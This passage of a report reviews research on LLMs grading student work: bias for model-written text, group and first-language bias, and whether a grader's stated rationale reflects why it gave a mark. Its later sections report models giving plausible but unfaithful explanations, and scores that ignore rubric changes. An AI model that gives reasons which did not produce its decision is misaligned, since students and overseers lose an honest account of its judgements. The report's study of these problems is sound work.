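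If a mathematics student proves a theorem in broken English, but every step is there and follows from the one before, taking marks off for the English is unfair because the exam tests mathematics. Wording counts only where it changes the mathematics. For example, "for every number there is a larger one" is true of the whole numbers, but "there is a number larger than every other" is false. A student who writes the second and means the first has made a mathematical error on paper, even if poor English caused it.

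If the rubric for a history essay gives, say, 10 marks out of 100 for academic register, an informal essay should lose some or all of those 10 marks. If it lost 19, Llama's average deduction for informal essays, at least nine would have come from criteria such as argument and evidence, which register should not affect.

Grading each criterion in a separate request can limit this leakage. Sunkavalli found that separate requests halved the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the scores. The Estonian researchers graded their nine criteria separately for the same reason. A lecturer can check whether this works by rewriting an answer in informal wording, which should lower the mark for register but not the mark for argument.

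If a rubric rewards "academic style", a model may still penalise correct but plain English more than the lecturer intends. In a further experiment, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the reviewing models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, although both were in correct academic English.

Formal prose can even be a fault in a reflective journal. A nursing student who writes "I honestly had no idea what to do" may show more reflection than one who submits a smooth paragraph about professional growth. If the grader marks down informality or doubt, it rewards the opposite of what the task asks for. The results for research papers written in hesitant language make this a reasonable worry, but none of these studies tested journals.

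### Text that a language model wrote

Students can now have a chatbot polish their wording or write the whole essay, and LLM graders often give such text high marks. The Estonian researchers had GPT-4.1 write 20 school-leaving essays and then grade them. It gave 19 of them the full 27 marks, whereas real students' essays averaged 18.2 under the same grading prompt. Of 764 student essays, one human grader gave full marks to seven and the other to two. A 2025 study by Bevilacqua and colleagues, cited in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), also found that LLM graders tend to rate GPT's text above human writing.

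High marks alone don't prove favouritism, because the essays may have been better. GPT-4.1 had received the marking criteria as writing advice, and no person graded its essays. Where people did grade essays written by models, they often preferred them too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three Korean readers gave 24 essays by older models an average of 71.8 out of 100, and six essays by school students an average of 53.4. Correct spelling and suitable register made up 44.7% of the gap. The students did best on natural phrasing and creative content, but the sample was tiny and the readers agreed poorly on those two qualities.

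AI can also improve an essay by teaching its author something. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 US undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with AI allowed for a randomly chosen group. That group's essays scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, averaged over human and LLM graders. A week later all the students wrote another essay without AI, and the group that had been allowed AI still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher. Students who had mainly let AI write for them kept no advantage in the second essay.

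A fairer test of favouritism has people and models judge the same texts, as Laurito and colleagues (2025) did with pairs of descriptions, one by a person and one by a model. Five models, all now old, chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing. The estimated extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the data would probably have revealed a preference of 3.4 points or more.

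Different models may favour the same kinds of writing because the wording is familiar. Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 gives higher scores to text whose wording is easier to predict. Much of the same wording will be predictable to models trained on similar material, whoever wrote it. If this is the cause, a university can't solve the problem by using a grading model from a different company than its students' chatbot.

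Results from other tasks are mixed. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent human-written ones, even after researchers controlled for quality. On mathematical proofs, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) compared model and human grades and found that OpenAI's o4-mini was too generous to OpenAI's models. Claude 3.7 also favoured those models, by 8.1%, but OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer points.

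Scale compression can also look like favouritism. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of conference papers and reviews in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*. Reviewers who used an LLM at first seemed to favour papers written with one by about 0.38 rating points, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for paper quality. These reviewers were lenient to all weak papers, and LLM-assisted papers were more often weak. In a class where the AI-assisted essays were the strong ones, the same compression would make the grader seem biased against them.

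### Students who write unaided

If an LLM grader favours polished text, students who write without AI fall behind those who use it, even where the rules forbid AI use. The unaided students can also lose marks outright if the university recalibrates grades to restore the usual class average. Suppose the grader gives five extra marks to AI-polished essays, and 60% of the class submit one. The class average rises by three marks. If the university then subtracts three marks from everybody, the unaided students end up three marks below what their work deserves and the others two above.

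To measure the extra marks, a researcher could have a model polish the language of real student essays without adding ideas. The LLM and lecturers who don't know which version they have would then mark the essays, and the researcher would compare how much each one's marks changed. None of these studies did this with university coursework, so the five marks in the example are an assumption.

Two methods have reduced models' preference for their own text in other settings. Chen and colleagues, whom Żatuchin cites, rewrote competing answers in one common style, which cut the preference by a third to a half. Yang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reports that scoring separate dimensions of quality cut it by an average of 31.5%. Rewriting every essay before grading would be risky at a university because the software might repair a weak argument or damage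 a good one.

Human markers can make the opposite error. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that raters gave much lower quality scores to essays they thought were "very likely AI". A student who writes polished prose without help could therefore gain marks from an LLM but lose them from a lecturer who suspects AI use.

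## Unequal marks for groups of students

Group bias is a gap in marks between groups of students whose work is of equal quality. For example, if a grader takes marks off for non-native phrasing, international students will get lower marks on average than home students who make the same points. Comparing the groups' average marks can't show whether there is bias, because the quality of their work may also differ.

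### Equal averages and equal treatment

Suppose every essay is either strong or weak, and each of two courses has 100 students from group A and 100 from group B.

| Course and group | Strong essays | Mark for a strong essay | Weak essays | Mark for a weak essay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, group A | 80 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 66 |
| History, group B | 40 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 58 |
| Law, group A | 50 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
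| Law, group B | 75 | 65 | 25 | 45 | 60 |

In the history course, group A averages eight marks more than group B only because it wrote more strong essays. A strong essay gets 70 whoever wrote it, so the marking shows no group bias. In the law course, the marking is biased against group B even though the averages are equal, because every student in group B gets five marks fewer than an equally good student in group A.

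Researchers measure unequal treatment in several ways. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) describes *overall score difference*, which shows whether the machine's marks differ from human marks by more in one group than in another. *Equal opportunity* requires that students who deserve a high mark are equally likely to get one, whatever their group. *Conditional score difference* compares the machine's marks for students from different groups who received the same human mark, and it comes closest to the definition of group bias.

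These measures can disagree when a grader compresses the scale. Researchers at ETS, an American testing organisation, had GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 essays by school pupils, and The Hechinger Report wrote that the model penalised Asian American students more than others. According to *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* (General, 2024), the average mark for all students was 3.7 from human markers and 2.8 from GPT-4o, a drop of 0.9. For Asian American students, the averages were 4.3 and 3.2, a drop of 1.1.

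Asian American students also had above-average human marks, and a grader that compresses the scale lowers the marks of strong work most. If GPT-4o's marks rose by only two-thirds of a point for each extra point from the human markers, a group 0.6 points above average would lose 0.2 points more than average, even without any group bias. The models that marked the British psychology assignments compressed the scale much more than that. The averages alone therefore can't show whether GPT-4o treated equally good essays differently.

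### When human marks are the measure of quality

Researchers usually rely on human marks to decide which pieces of work are of equal quality. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, for example, requires that a machine's scores not be systematically higher or lower than human scores for any group. If the lecturers who gave the human scores were biased, a machine that copied their bias would pass this test and an unbiased machine would fail it.

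Random errors in human marks can make an unbiased grader look biased to a researcher who compares students with the same human mark. Suppose group A's work is worth 65 on average and group B's is worth 55, and two markers' marks correlate at 0.7 within each group. If a student from each group gets 60, the one from group A was probably marked too low, and the one from group B too high. The best estimates of their essays' worth are 61.5 and 58.5. A perfect grader would therefore give group A's students three more marks on average than group B's students with the same human mark of 60.

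Human markers show bias in experiments. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 20 studies with 1,935 graders who had received irrelevant information about a student, such as ethnic background, attractiveness or poor earlier work. Overall, the information had a statistically significant effect on the grades.

In *What's in a Name?*, Chowdhury, Klauzner and Slonim (2020) tested whether students' names affected their marks at an Australian university. In the university's records, students with Chinese names averaged 14.1 marks less than students with White names in one course and 6.6 less in another. The researchers copied 101 real exam scripts and randomly gave them White names, Chinese names, or a White first name with a Chinese surname. They then hired 14 markers, who believed they were marking ordinary replacement exams.

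On average, a script got slightly more marks with a Chinese name than with a White one, so markers' reactions to names can't explain the large gaps in the records. But the averages don't show what happened at the pass mark, where scripts with Chinese names were up to 26.1 percentage points less likely to get a mark just above the boundary, and those with mixed names up to 19.5 points less likely.

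Universities that have started hiding students' names from markers have seen little change in marks. *The effect of an anonymous grading reform* (Jansson and Tyrefors, 2025) analysed 1.83 million marks from Stockholm University, where written exams became anonymous in 2009 but theses and presentations did not. Women's exam marks rose by about 0.035 standard deviations relative to men's, which is about a third of a mark if the standard deviation is ten marks. The gain came from smaller classes and from departments where most teachers were men.

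*A quasi-experimental study of ethnic and gender bias in university grading* (Bischoff, Ejrnæs and Rubin, 2021) compared 898 statistics exams at Roskilde University in Denmark from before and after a change in whether examiners saw students' names. On a scale from −3 to 12, students with ethnic-minority names averaged 2.7 points less than the others when examiners saw the names and 3.2 points less when they did not. The difference between these gaps was not significant, and the raw gap did not depend on examiners seeing names. *A large-scale examination of the effectiveness of anonymous marking* (Hinton and Higson, 2017), which used records of 30,674 students at a UK university, also found that anonymity had a negligible effect on the gaps between groups.

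A clear rubric may help where names do affect marks. Education Next (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers were more likely to rate a piece of writing at or above grade level if they thought its author was a White child rather than a Black child. The difference nearly disappeared when they used a rubric with specific criteria.

All these results concern what markers know about a student. They don't show whether markers react to the wording of an anonymous script, so anonymous human marks may still be a biased measure of quality.

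### First languages in the TOEFL essays

The largest study of first language and LLM grading uses essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 3 27B on 480 marked essays and had it score 12,100 others, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 first languages. The model scored them from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. At least two trained people had also scored each essay, but the public data give their combined score only as low (1–2), medium (2.5–3.5) or high (4–5).

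The model put 78% of the essays in the same band as the human raters did, but within each band it gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high ones and 0.21 among low ones. The 11 languages ranked in nearly the same order in all three bands.

The difference put strong East Asian writers at a disadvantage. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the high band, the model also rated 86% of those by German speakers as high, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Of the essays in the low band, it raised 51% of the European ones to medium, but only 34% of the East Asian ones.

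Gayed offers two explanations. The model's scores may depend on features of the writing that come from the student's first language, such as sentence structure, in a way the rubric does not intend, which would be bias. Or the European essays may have been better than the East Asian ones in the same band. The "high" band includes essays that deserve a 4 and essays that deserve a 5, so different scores within it can be correct.

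Gayed's figures allow a rough check on the second explanation. Even a perfectly accurate grader would produce a gap, because the bands are wide and the human scores contain errors. The share of essays in each band gives the size of that gap, assuming that human scores follow a bell curve in each region and that two independent human scorings would correlate at 0.8.

| Human band | Gap in the model's scores | Gap expected from a perfect grader |
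|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | about 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | about 0.17 |
| High | 0.30 | about 0.22 |

On these assumptions, real differences in quality would account for between half and three-quarters of each gap. The exact shares depend on how reliable the human scores were.

The model's scores follow how well each language group writes English more closely than they follow the division between Europe and East Asia. Human raters scored Hindi speakers almost as high as German speakers, and the model gave Hindi speakers an advantage similar to that of French speakers. The model scored Arabic speakers, who had few essays in the high band, about as far below the average for their band as Chinese speakers. Across the 11 languages, a group's share of essays in the high band correlates at 0.94 with how far the model scored that group above or below the average within each band.

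That doesn't rule out bias, since a model that gave too much weight to fluent English would produce much the same order. Gayed notes that the original half-point scores, or new human scores for a sample of the essays, could settle the question. In a study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), which Gayed reviews, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also scored German speakers most generously, so an error peculiar to one model is less likely. However, that study had only four language groups and 880 essays from the same collection.

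### When the model can guess a writer's background

An essay can still reveal things about a student when the prompt leaves out their name. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to guess from an essay whether its author was a native English speaker and, in a separate session, to score the same essay from 1 to 6. The 5,592 essays covered six topics and were by American school pupils, not university students.

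GPT-4o named a language background for 99% of the essays and was right about 82% of the time. On five of the six topics, about 93% or more of the writers were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been right more often. Only the essays on distance learning give good evidence that the model could detect language background, since 75% of their writers were native speakers and GPT-4o was right for 86%. It guessed the writer's gender for only 8% of essays, but 92% of those guesses were correct.

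Across all topics, when GPT-4o had correctly guessed a writer's language background, its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native ones. When it had guessed wrongly or not at all, its errors were slightly smaller for non-native writers. Its scores showed little sign of gender bias in either case.

A correct guess was associated with larger errors for non-native writers on three of the six topics, smaller errors on one, and no significant difference on the other two. Five of the topics had only 26 to 60 non-native writers each, and splitting them by whether the guess was correct made the groups even smaller. Distance learning, the only topic with a large sample (374 non-native writers), was one of the three with larger errors.

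Yang and colleagues can't show that the model made larger errors because it recognised a writer as non-native. Essays with many features typical of learners are easier to recognise, and those features may themselves make the essays hard to score. The model also made its guess about the writer and scored the essay in separate sessions, so the guess could not have influenced the score. Larger errors also don't necessarily mean lower marks.

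A single university course would also have too few non-native speakers to detect a gap of a few marks. Suppose a class has 270 native and 30 non-native speakers, and the standard deviation of the machine's errors is 9.5 marks, roughly what it was on the psychology assignments. The difference between the groups' average errors then has a standard error of about 1.8 marks, so a three-mark penalty for non-native speakers would not show up as statistically significant.

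### Studies that found little or no gap

Several researchers have looked for group bias and found little. Yancey and colleagues (2023), cited by Yang and colleagues, found no significant difference in GPT-4's scoring by gender or first language. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested models trained to score a French-language exam and found no bias by gender or language in the main analysis. A small language bias appeared in only one of ten trained versions, and only among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly.

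Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, had GPT-4o mark about 5,200 essays by American school pupils and called the bias "minimal". GPT-4o's average mark for each group was close to the human average. The largest gap between groups was 0.71 standard deviations, with Asian or Pacific Islander students scoring higher than Black students. Human markers had also scored Asian or Pacific Islander students higher.

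Most of these studies compare raw averages, so they can't distinguish bias from differences in quality. Burleigh and colleagues therefore recommend comparing Black and Asian students whose work is equally good. They also found that GPT-4o gave no essay the top score of 6, which lowered the marks of the best students in every group.

### Changing only the name or label

Researchers can avoid having to measure the quality of a piece of work by giving a model the same work twice and changing only the information about its author. Any consistent difference in marks then comes from that information, whether or not human markers are biased.

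In 2023, Warr and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's scores changed with the prompt's description of the student. Mishra reports in *BAIS* that the model gave higher scores when the prompt mentioned the student's race than when it did not, but that its scores for Black and White students did not differ significantly. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), which reviews the same line of work, adds that scores were lower when the prompt described a low-income background or a weak school. The experiment used GPT-3.5, so it provides little evidence about current models.

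Clues can also appear in the work itself. Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *GenAI is Racist. Period*, changed one word of an essay so that the student prepared to learn by listening to either rap or classical music. Despite the title, five models gave the two versions only slightly different scores.

*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a conference paper from April 2026, found a larger effect in mathematics. Eight models graded two versions of a student's work 30 times each. Both versions had four of six answers right, but one mentioned an expensive supermarket, a Tesla and violin recitals, while the other mentioned a discount store, a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the richer-sounding version about ten points more out of 100, and GPT-4 Turbo gave it two more.

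Five other models gave both versions full marks every time, but only because they missed that a third of the answers were wrong. The experiment also used just one pair of texts. Grading them 30 times shows that the difference is repeatable, but not that it would appear with other students' work. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) provides even less evidence, a single example in which ChatGPT gave identical work one point out of two for a White student and none for a Black student.

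Two more studies found that information about a student can change written feedback. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models comment on 600 school essays, varying the description of the student for each essay. When the prompt gave the student's race, or described the student as disabled or still learning English, the models often praised more and criticised less. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that clues to gender also changed the feedback. The effect was greater when the clue was implicit than when the prompt stated the gender.

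Softer feedback can deprive students of advice they need, but it doesn't necessarily change their mark. If the model writes its comment before giving the mark, a gentler comment could raise the mark, but neither study tested this.

Two experiments on related tasks suggest that names and origins affect models' judgments. In *Name of Thrones*, models judged students' competence from their names alone, and a Western first name raised the perceived status of East and Southeast Asian students, especially girls. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that models judged identical texts differently depending on the stated author, with a strong bias against Chinese authors. Universities can avoid this kind of bias by removing names and nationalities before grading, but this is harder when the work itself reveals the student's background, as in a reflective essay about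 growing up in Shanghai.

Results for one model may not hold for its successor. When models selected students in comparisons cited by Jadhav and colleagues, the size and direction of the bias varied between versions.

### The training-data argument

The usual explanation for such biases is that models learn them from human writing. Tan told The Hechinger Report that models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". This is plausible, but Tan's experiment did not test it. Applied to ways of writing, the explanation assumes that the training texts link some ways of writing with low quality, that the model learns this link, and that the link affects its marks.

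None of these studies examined the models' training texts. Human markers' biases make it plausible that the texts associate dialects or learners' English with poor work, but the experiments on university markers concern names, and models learn from far more than marked essays. To test for this association, researchers would need to search the texts for cases where people treat such English as a sign of poor work. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models because the companies don't publish their training data.

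The evidence about what models learn is better. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models preferred to continue a text in standard English even when it began in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Grammatical features triggered this preference most strongly. But a model might prefer standard English because it is far more common in the training texts, without having learned that the dialect is worse.

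*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing judgements of quality. It examined reward models, which developers train on human preferences and use to score a language model's replies during training. These models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English than to matching texts in standard English. Their scores also matched human preferences less often for the texts in African American English, by four percentage points on average. Training with such a reward model could make a language model favour standard English too, but neither paper tested the marking of student work.

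In an experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, models gave essays lower marks when they were rewritten with non-native phrasing. This is only partial evidence of bias. The models may have learned a bias against such phrasing, or the rewriting may have made the arguments less clear.

Gayed checked whether the gaps in the TOEFL scores came from the mix of languages in the 480 fine-tuning essays, and found that languages with many essays had no advantage over those with few. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number, 56 and 52, but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Chinese speakers had written the most, 83, and also scored below average.

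The check covers only how many fine-tuning essays each group had written. The human marks on those essays could still have been biased, and Gemma had been trained on a vast amount of other text before Gayed fine-tuned it. So the result neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the original training caused the gaps.

A direct test of the whole argument would train two models on texts that differ only in how they treat a way of writing, then compare the marks the models give to the same essays. That would be expensive with a large model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* suggests a cheaper experiment. Its researchers found a direction in each model's internal calculations that corresponds to dialect, and shifted the model's preference by adding that direction while the model ran. If the same adjustment raised the marks for essays in the dialect and left other marks unchanged,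 it would show that the learned preference affects grading, but not which training texts produced that preference.

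## Whether a model's explanation shows why it gave a mark

The word "transparency" covers four different things in AI marking:

- The university tells students that a language model marked their work.
- It publishes the rubric and the prompt, so students can read the instructions the model received.
- Each student gets reasons for their own mark.
- Somebody understands the calculations inside the model that turned the essay into a mark.

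A university can disclose its use of AI and publish its instructions more easily than it can explain why the model gave a mark. An LLM grader will write a rationale for every mark if the prompt asks for one, but the rationale can fit the rubric and sound convincing while having little to do with how the model produced the mark.

### Reasons that did not produce the mark

The reasons a model states for a mark may not be the ones that produced it, so stating them doesn't by itself make the decision transparent. Suppose a model gives a 900-word essay 58 mainly because it is short, then comments that the evidence is thin. The comment may be accurate, but if a 1,500-word essay with equally thin evidence would have got 65, it doesn't explain why this essay got 58.

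An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual reason for the mark. If a model gives a low mark to an essay with thin evidence because the essay is only 900 words long, the explanation "The evidence is thin" is accurate but not faithful. "The essay is only 900 words long" would be faithful, though it would be a bad reason for a low mark if the rubric does not mention length.

A rationale written after the mark cannot have influenced it, so the order of the reply matters. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives a prompt that has the model first describe what it observes in the student's answer, then explain how this leads to a mark, and only then give the mark. In this order, the rationale can affect the mark, but so can everything else in the prompt, including the length of the essay. The rationale and the mark can even contradict each other.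 Habibullah and colleagues checked two sets of results by hand and found that, among answers with a mark of zero, 20% in one set and 43% in the other had a rationale that listed partial credit.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested explanations by changing information that should not matter. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, not student work. In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. The prompt allowed ties, but when the models gave a verdict followed by a short explanation, they almost never declared a tie, so they were explaining preferences between equivalent summaries.

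Tapwal and colleagues then added false labels saying which summary came from a language model and which from older software, and afterwards revealed the true labels. The summaries stayed the same, but 76–85% of the verdicts changed after the reveal. Telling the models to consider four criteria hardly helped. Having them first quote evidence for each criterion and then score using only those notes cut the changes to 5–22%. They report no margins of error. They regard this stability as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. For example, a grader that ignores labels could still base its marks on length.

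### Reasons that resemble a lecturer's

Another way to judge a model's rationale is to compare it with a human marker's. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) does this for emails that 30 US college students wrote in Chinese. Seven models, all now old, scored the emails from 0 to 6 and gave reasons. The researchers converted each rationale into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the models' lists were to those of one certified rater. A similarity of 1 means that the numbers in two lists are in the same proportions, and 0 means that the lists are unrelated.

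| Model | Agreement with the rater's scores (QWK) | Similarity of reasons when scores matched | Similarity when scores differed by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The safest reading of Hua and colleagues' figures is that the similarity between a model's reasons and the rater's had no clear relation to whether their scores agreed. They conclude that reasons are more similar when scores match, but for six of the seven models, the reasons were on average more similar when the scores differed by one point than when they matched. These differences are small, and each is based on 19 emails or fewer.

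Even if a model's comments matched the rater's perfectly, they might not give the real reasons for the model's scores. The models had received the scoring guidelines, along with example answers from the exam board's website or from work the same rater had marked. A model that scored by length could use that material to write comments about vocabulary and task completion that looked much like the rater's. The comparison also works only if the rater's comments explain the rater's scores, which nobody tested.

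### Deleting the decisive passage

Researchers can test whether a rationale is faithful by changing the input and checking whether the mark changes. If a rationale calls the third paragraph of an essay decisive, a researcher can delete that paragraph and have the model grade the essay again in a fresh conversation, repeating this several times to average out random variation. The researcher then does the same with a randomly chosen passage of similar length. If the mark falls by six points without the third paragraph and by one without the random passage, the rationale identified something that affected the mark. Similar falls would suggest that the third paragraph mattered no more than the random passage.

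Deleting a passage to test whether it affected the mark can mislead in both directions. If an essay makes its best point twice, deleting either passage does not change the mark, even though the point was decisive. Deletion can also leave the next paragraph referring to something missing, and the model may take marks off for the confusion.

A method called SHAP handles repetition better than a deletion test does. It estimates how much each passage contributes to the score by comparing scores for many combinations of passages. If two passages make the same point, each gets half the credit. Suppose a model gives an essay 40 marks without passages A and B, 50 with only A, 44 with only B, and 62 with both. A adds 10 marks if it goes in first and 18 if it goes in second, so its SHAP value is the average, 14. B adds 4 or 12, which averages 8. Together they account for the full rise of 22 marks.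 In a deletion test, removing A lowers the mark by 18 and removing B lowers it by 12, a total of 30, because both deletions count the benefit of having the two passages together.

Twenty sentences have more than a million combinations, so the software has to estimate each sentence's contribution from a sample of them. Even this takes a lot of computation with a large model.

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) compared the sentences SHAP identified as influential with those LLMs selected, but the models were scoring teaching rather than student work. They read 1,230 transcripts of 15-minute segments of primary-school maths lessons and scored the teacher's feedback to pupils from 1 to 7. The researchers used SHAP to pick the ten most influential sentences for small language models they had fine-tuned. The LLMs listed their own ten, so the "rationales" in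 this study are lists of sentences without any written argument. The researchers then deleted the sentences one by one and rescored the transcript each time.

| Scoring model | Who chose the sentences | Average fall in score per chosen sentence | Average fall per random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
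| Qwen3 235B | the model itself | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the model itself | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | the model itself | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP gives more faithful explanations than LLMs do, and part of their evidence supports this. Deleting the sentences that SHAP picked for a small model often also changed the LLMs' scores, while deleting the sentences that the LLMs picked had little effect on the small models' scores. SHAP and the LLMs picked only one or two of the same sentences out of ten.

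The researchers calculated SHAP only for the small models, so they never compared an LLM's choices with a SHAP analysis of the same LLM. Qwen3 235B's own choices had the largest effect in the table, while Mistral Small's were hardly better than random. These results suggest that some LLMs are much better than others at identifying what affects their scores. The averages also understate some influence, because a sentence that raises the score and one that lowers it cancel out.

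None of these models scored the lessons well. The most accurate small model was off by 0.96 points on average, no better than giving every lesson the median score, and all the LLMs did worse. SHAP can accurately show how a model scores lessons even when the scores are inaccurate.

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) used SHAP indirectly to examine how a fine-tuned DeBERTa model scored school essays. They measured 61 features of each essay, such as sentence length and range of vocabulary, and trained a simpler model to predict DeBERTa's scores from these features. The simpler model reproduced 81–95% of the variation in DeBERTa's scores, and SHAP showed which features the simpler model relied on. Separate DeBERTa models scored expression and conventions (grammar, punctuation and so on), yet 75–90% of the 20 most important features were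 the same for both.

For conventions, features that match the rubric accounted for only 12–18% of the importance, compared with 90–95% for expression. This doesn't prove DeBERTa ignored grammar, because the 61 features included only crude measures of it. Hemenway and Wolfe also warn that their method describes patterns in the scores, not the calculations inside DeBERTa.

### Changing the mark scheme

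Rationales usually refer to the rubric as well as the student's work, and researchers can test whether the mark depends on the rubric by changing it. In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the mark schemes for biology questions at the level of GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at 16. They chose alterations for which they could calculate exactly how much each mark should change, then divided the actual change by the correct one. A ratio of 1 means the mark changed by the correct amount, and 0 means it did not change.

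When the researchers shifted the mark bands, the ratio for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, differed from 1 by only 0.09 on average. When they rescaled the total number of points, the average difference was 0.73, which special training reduced to 0.50. These figures leave out marks of zero, which none of the changes should affect. The model's rationale could therefore cite the new points scheme correctly even when the mark did not follow it.

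*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar test on health advice. The researchers kept the criterion the same and replaced an answer that met it with one that broke it, or the reverse. The verdict should have changed every time, but it changed in only 37.7% of the pairs. Another model had written the answers, so some of them may not have met or broken the criterion as intended. The rubric does have some effect on marks, since Lin found that scores rose when the official answer was missing. To pass these tests, however, a model must change the mark by the right amount when the standard or the answer changes.

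### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the numbers a model computes as it reads an essay. *Inside the Scorer*, a study from October 2026, did this with 25 open models and 75 answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan. The researchers first checked whether the numbers contained information about quality. Averaged across the models, a simple formula applied to these numbers could predict 77% of the variation in human scores for the longest task and 43% for the shortest.

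To find out how the models represent each criterion, the researchers had another model damage good answers in one respect at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters correctly identified the damaged criterion in all 104 cases. The researchers defined a criterion's "direction" as the average difference between the numbers for the original and damaged answers. In the two longer tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly separate, so the models represented something like the rubric's distinctions.

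The researchers then added these directions to the models' calculations during scoring. If a model used grammar as a separate criterion, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of an answer with damaged grammar much more than adding the vocabulary direction would. Both raised it by nearly the same amount. Across all criteria, the matching direction raised scores by 0.007 points more than a non-matching one, on scales that go up to 5 or 6. This difference was about 2% of the matching direction's effect, and only about 8% even among the quarter of directions that the researchers had measured most reliably.

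The criteria seem to affect the score mainly through one shared mechanism. If such a model wrote that an essay had lost two marks for grammar, the comment might not reflect a separate judgement of grammar, though the study did not test any explanations. The finding may not apply to the models that universities use for grading, because all 25 models tested were small, with at most 10.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and none had the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. Their scores also agreed only modestly with the human ones, with a median correlation of 0.41.

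A university can make part of the process easier to explain without understanding the model's internal calculations. The Duolingo English Test, as *Inside the Scorer* describes it, lets a language model's rating affect only the sub-skill it belongs to, so the company can measure how much each one contributes to the result. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the model answers a series of separate checks and a fixed rule combines the answers, so the researchers can calculate each check's exact share of the grader's correct and incorrect fail decisions. A student could then see that an essay failed because of, say, the check on sources, but why the model decided that the essay failed that check would still be unknown.

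### Human markers rationalise too

Defenders of AI marking can reply that lecturers also decide first and find reasons afterwards. A lecturer may settle on an upper second after two pages and then write a comment that fits. The halo effect, in which a general impression influences the scores for separate criteria, gives some indirect evidence for this. On two sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that trained raters' scores for different criteria still correlated at 0.36 to 0.59 after allowing for the overall quality of the essay. The median correlation for the models was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other. These values depend heavily on how they are calculated, and Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unsettled. Still, a lecturer's comment about weak structure may partly reflect a low opinion of the whole essay.

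The reply is fair about written comments, but it doesn't support the claim that stated reasons make a decision transparent, because it also gives grounds for doubting the lecturer's comments.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer in a Thai bar exam that reached the right conclusions without citing the relevant section of the law. Three examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 considered the missing citation decisive, while the other two gave credit because the candidate had made the argument that the section contains. These reasons may not show what first led each examiner to a mark, but they do show that the examiners disagreed about a rule, which an exam board can settle.

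The board could ask the first examiner whether a citation alone would have raised the mark from 1 to 8, and whether other candidates had also lost nearly all their marks for leaving it out. The examiner can reread the script, compare it with others, admit that the reason does not justify the mark and change it. Some of the examiner's answers may be rationalisations too, but they commit the examiner to a rule that colleagues can check against the other scripts.

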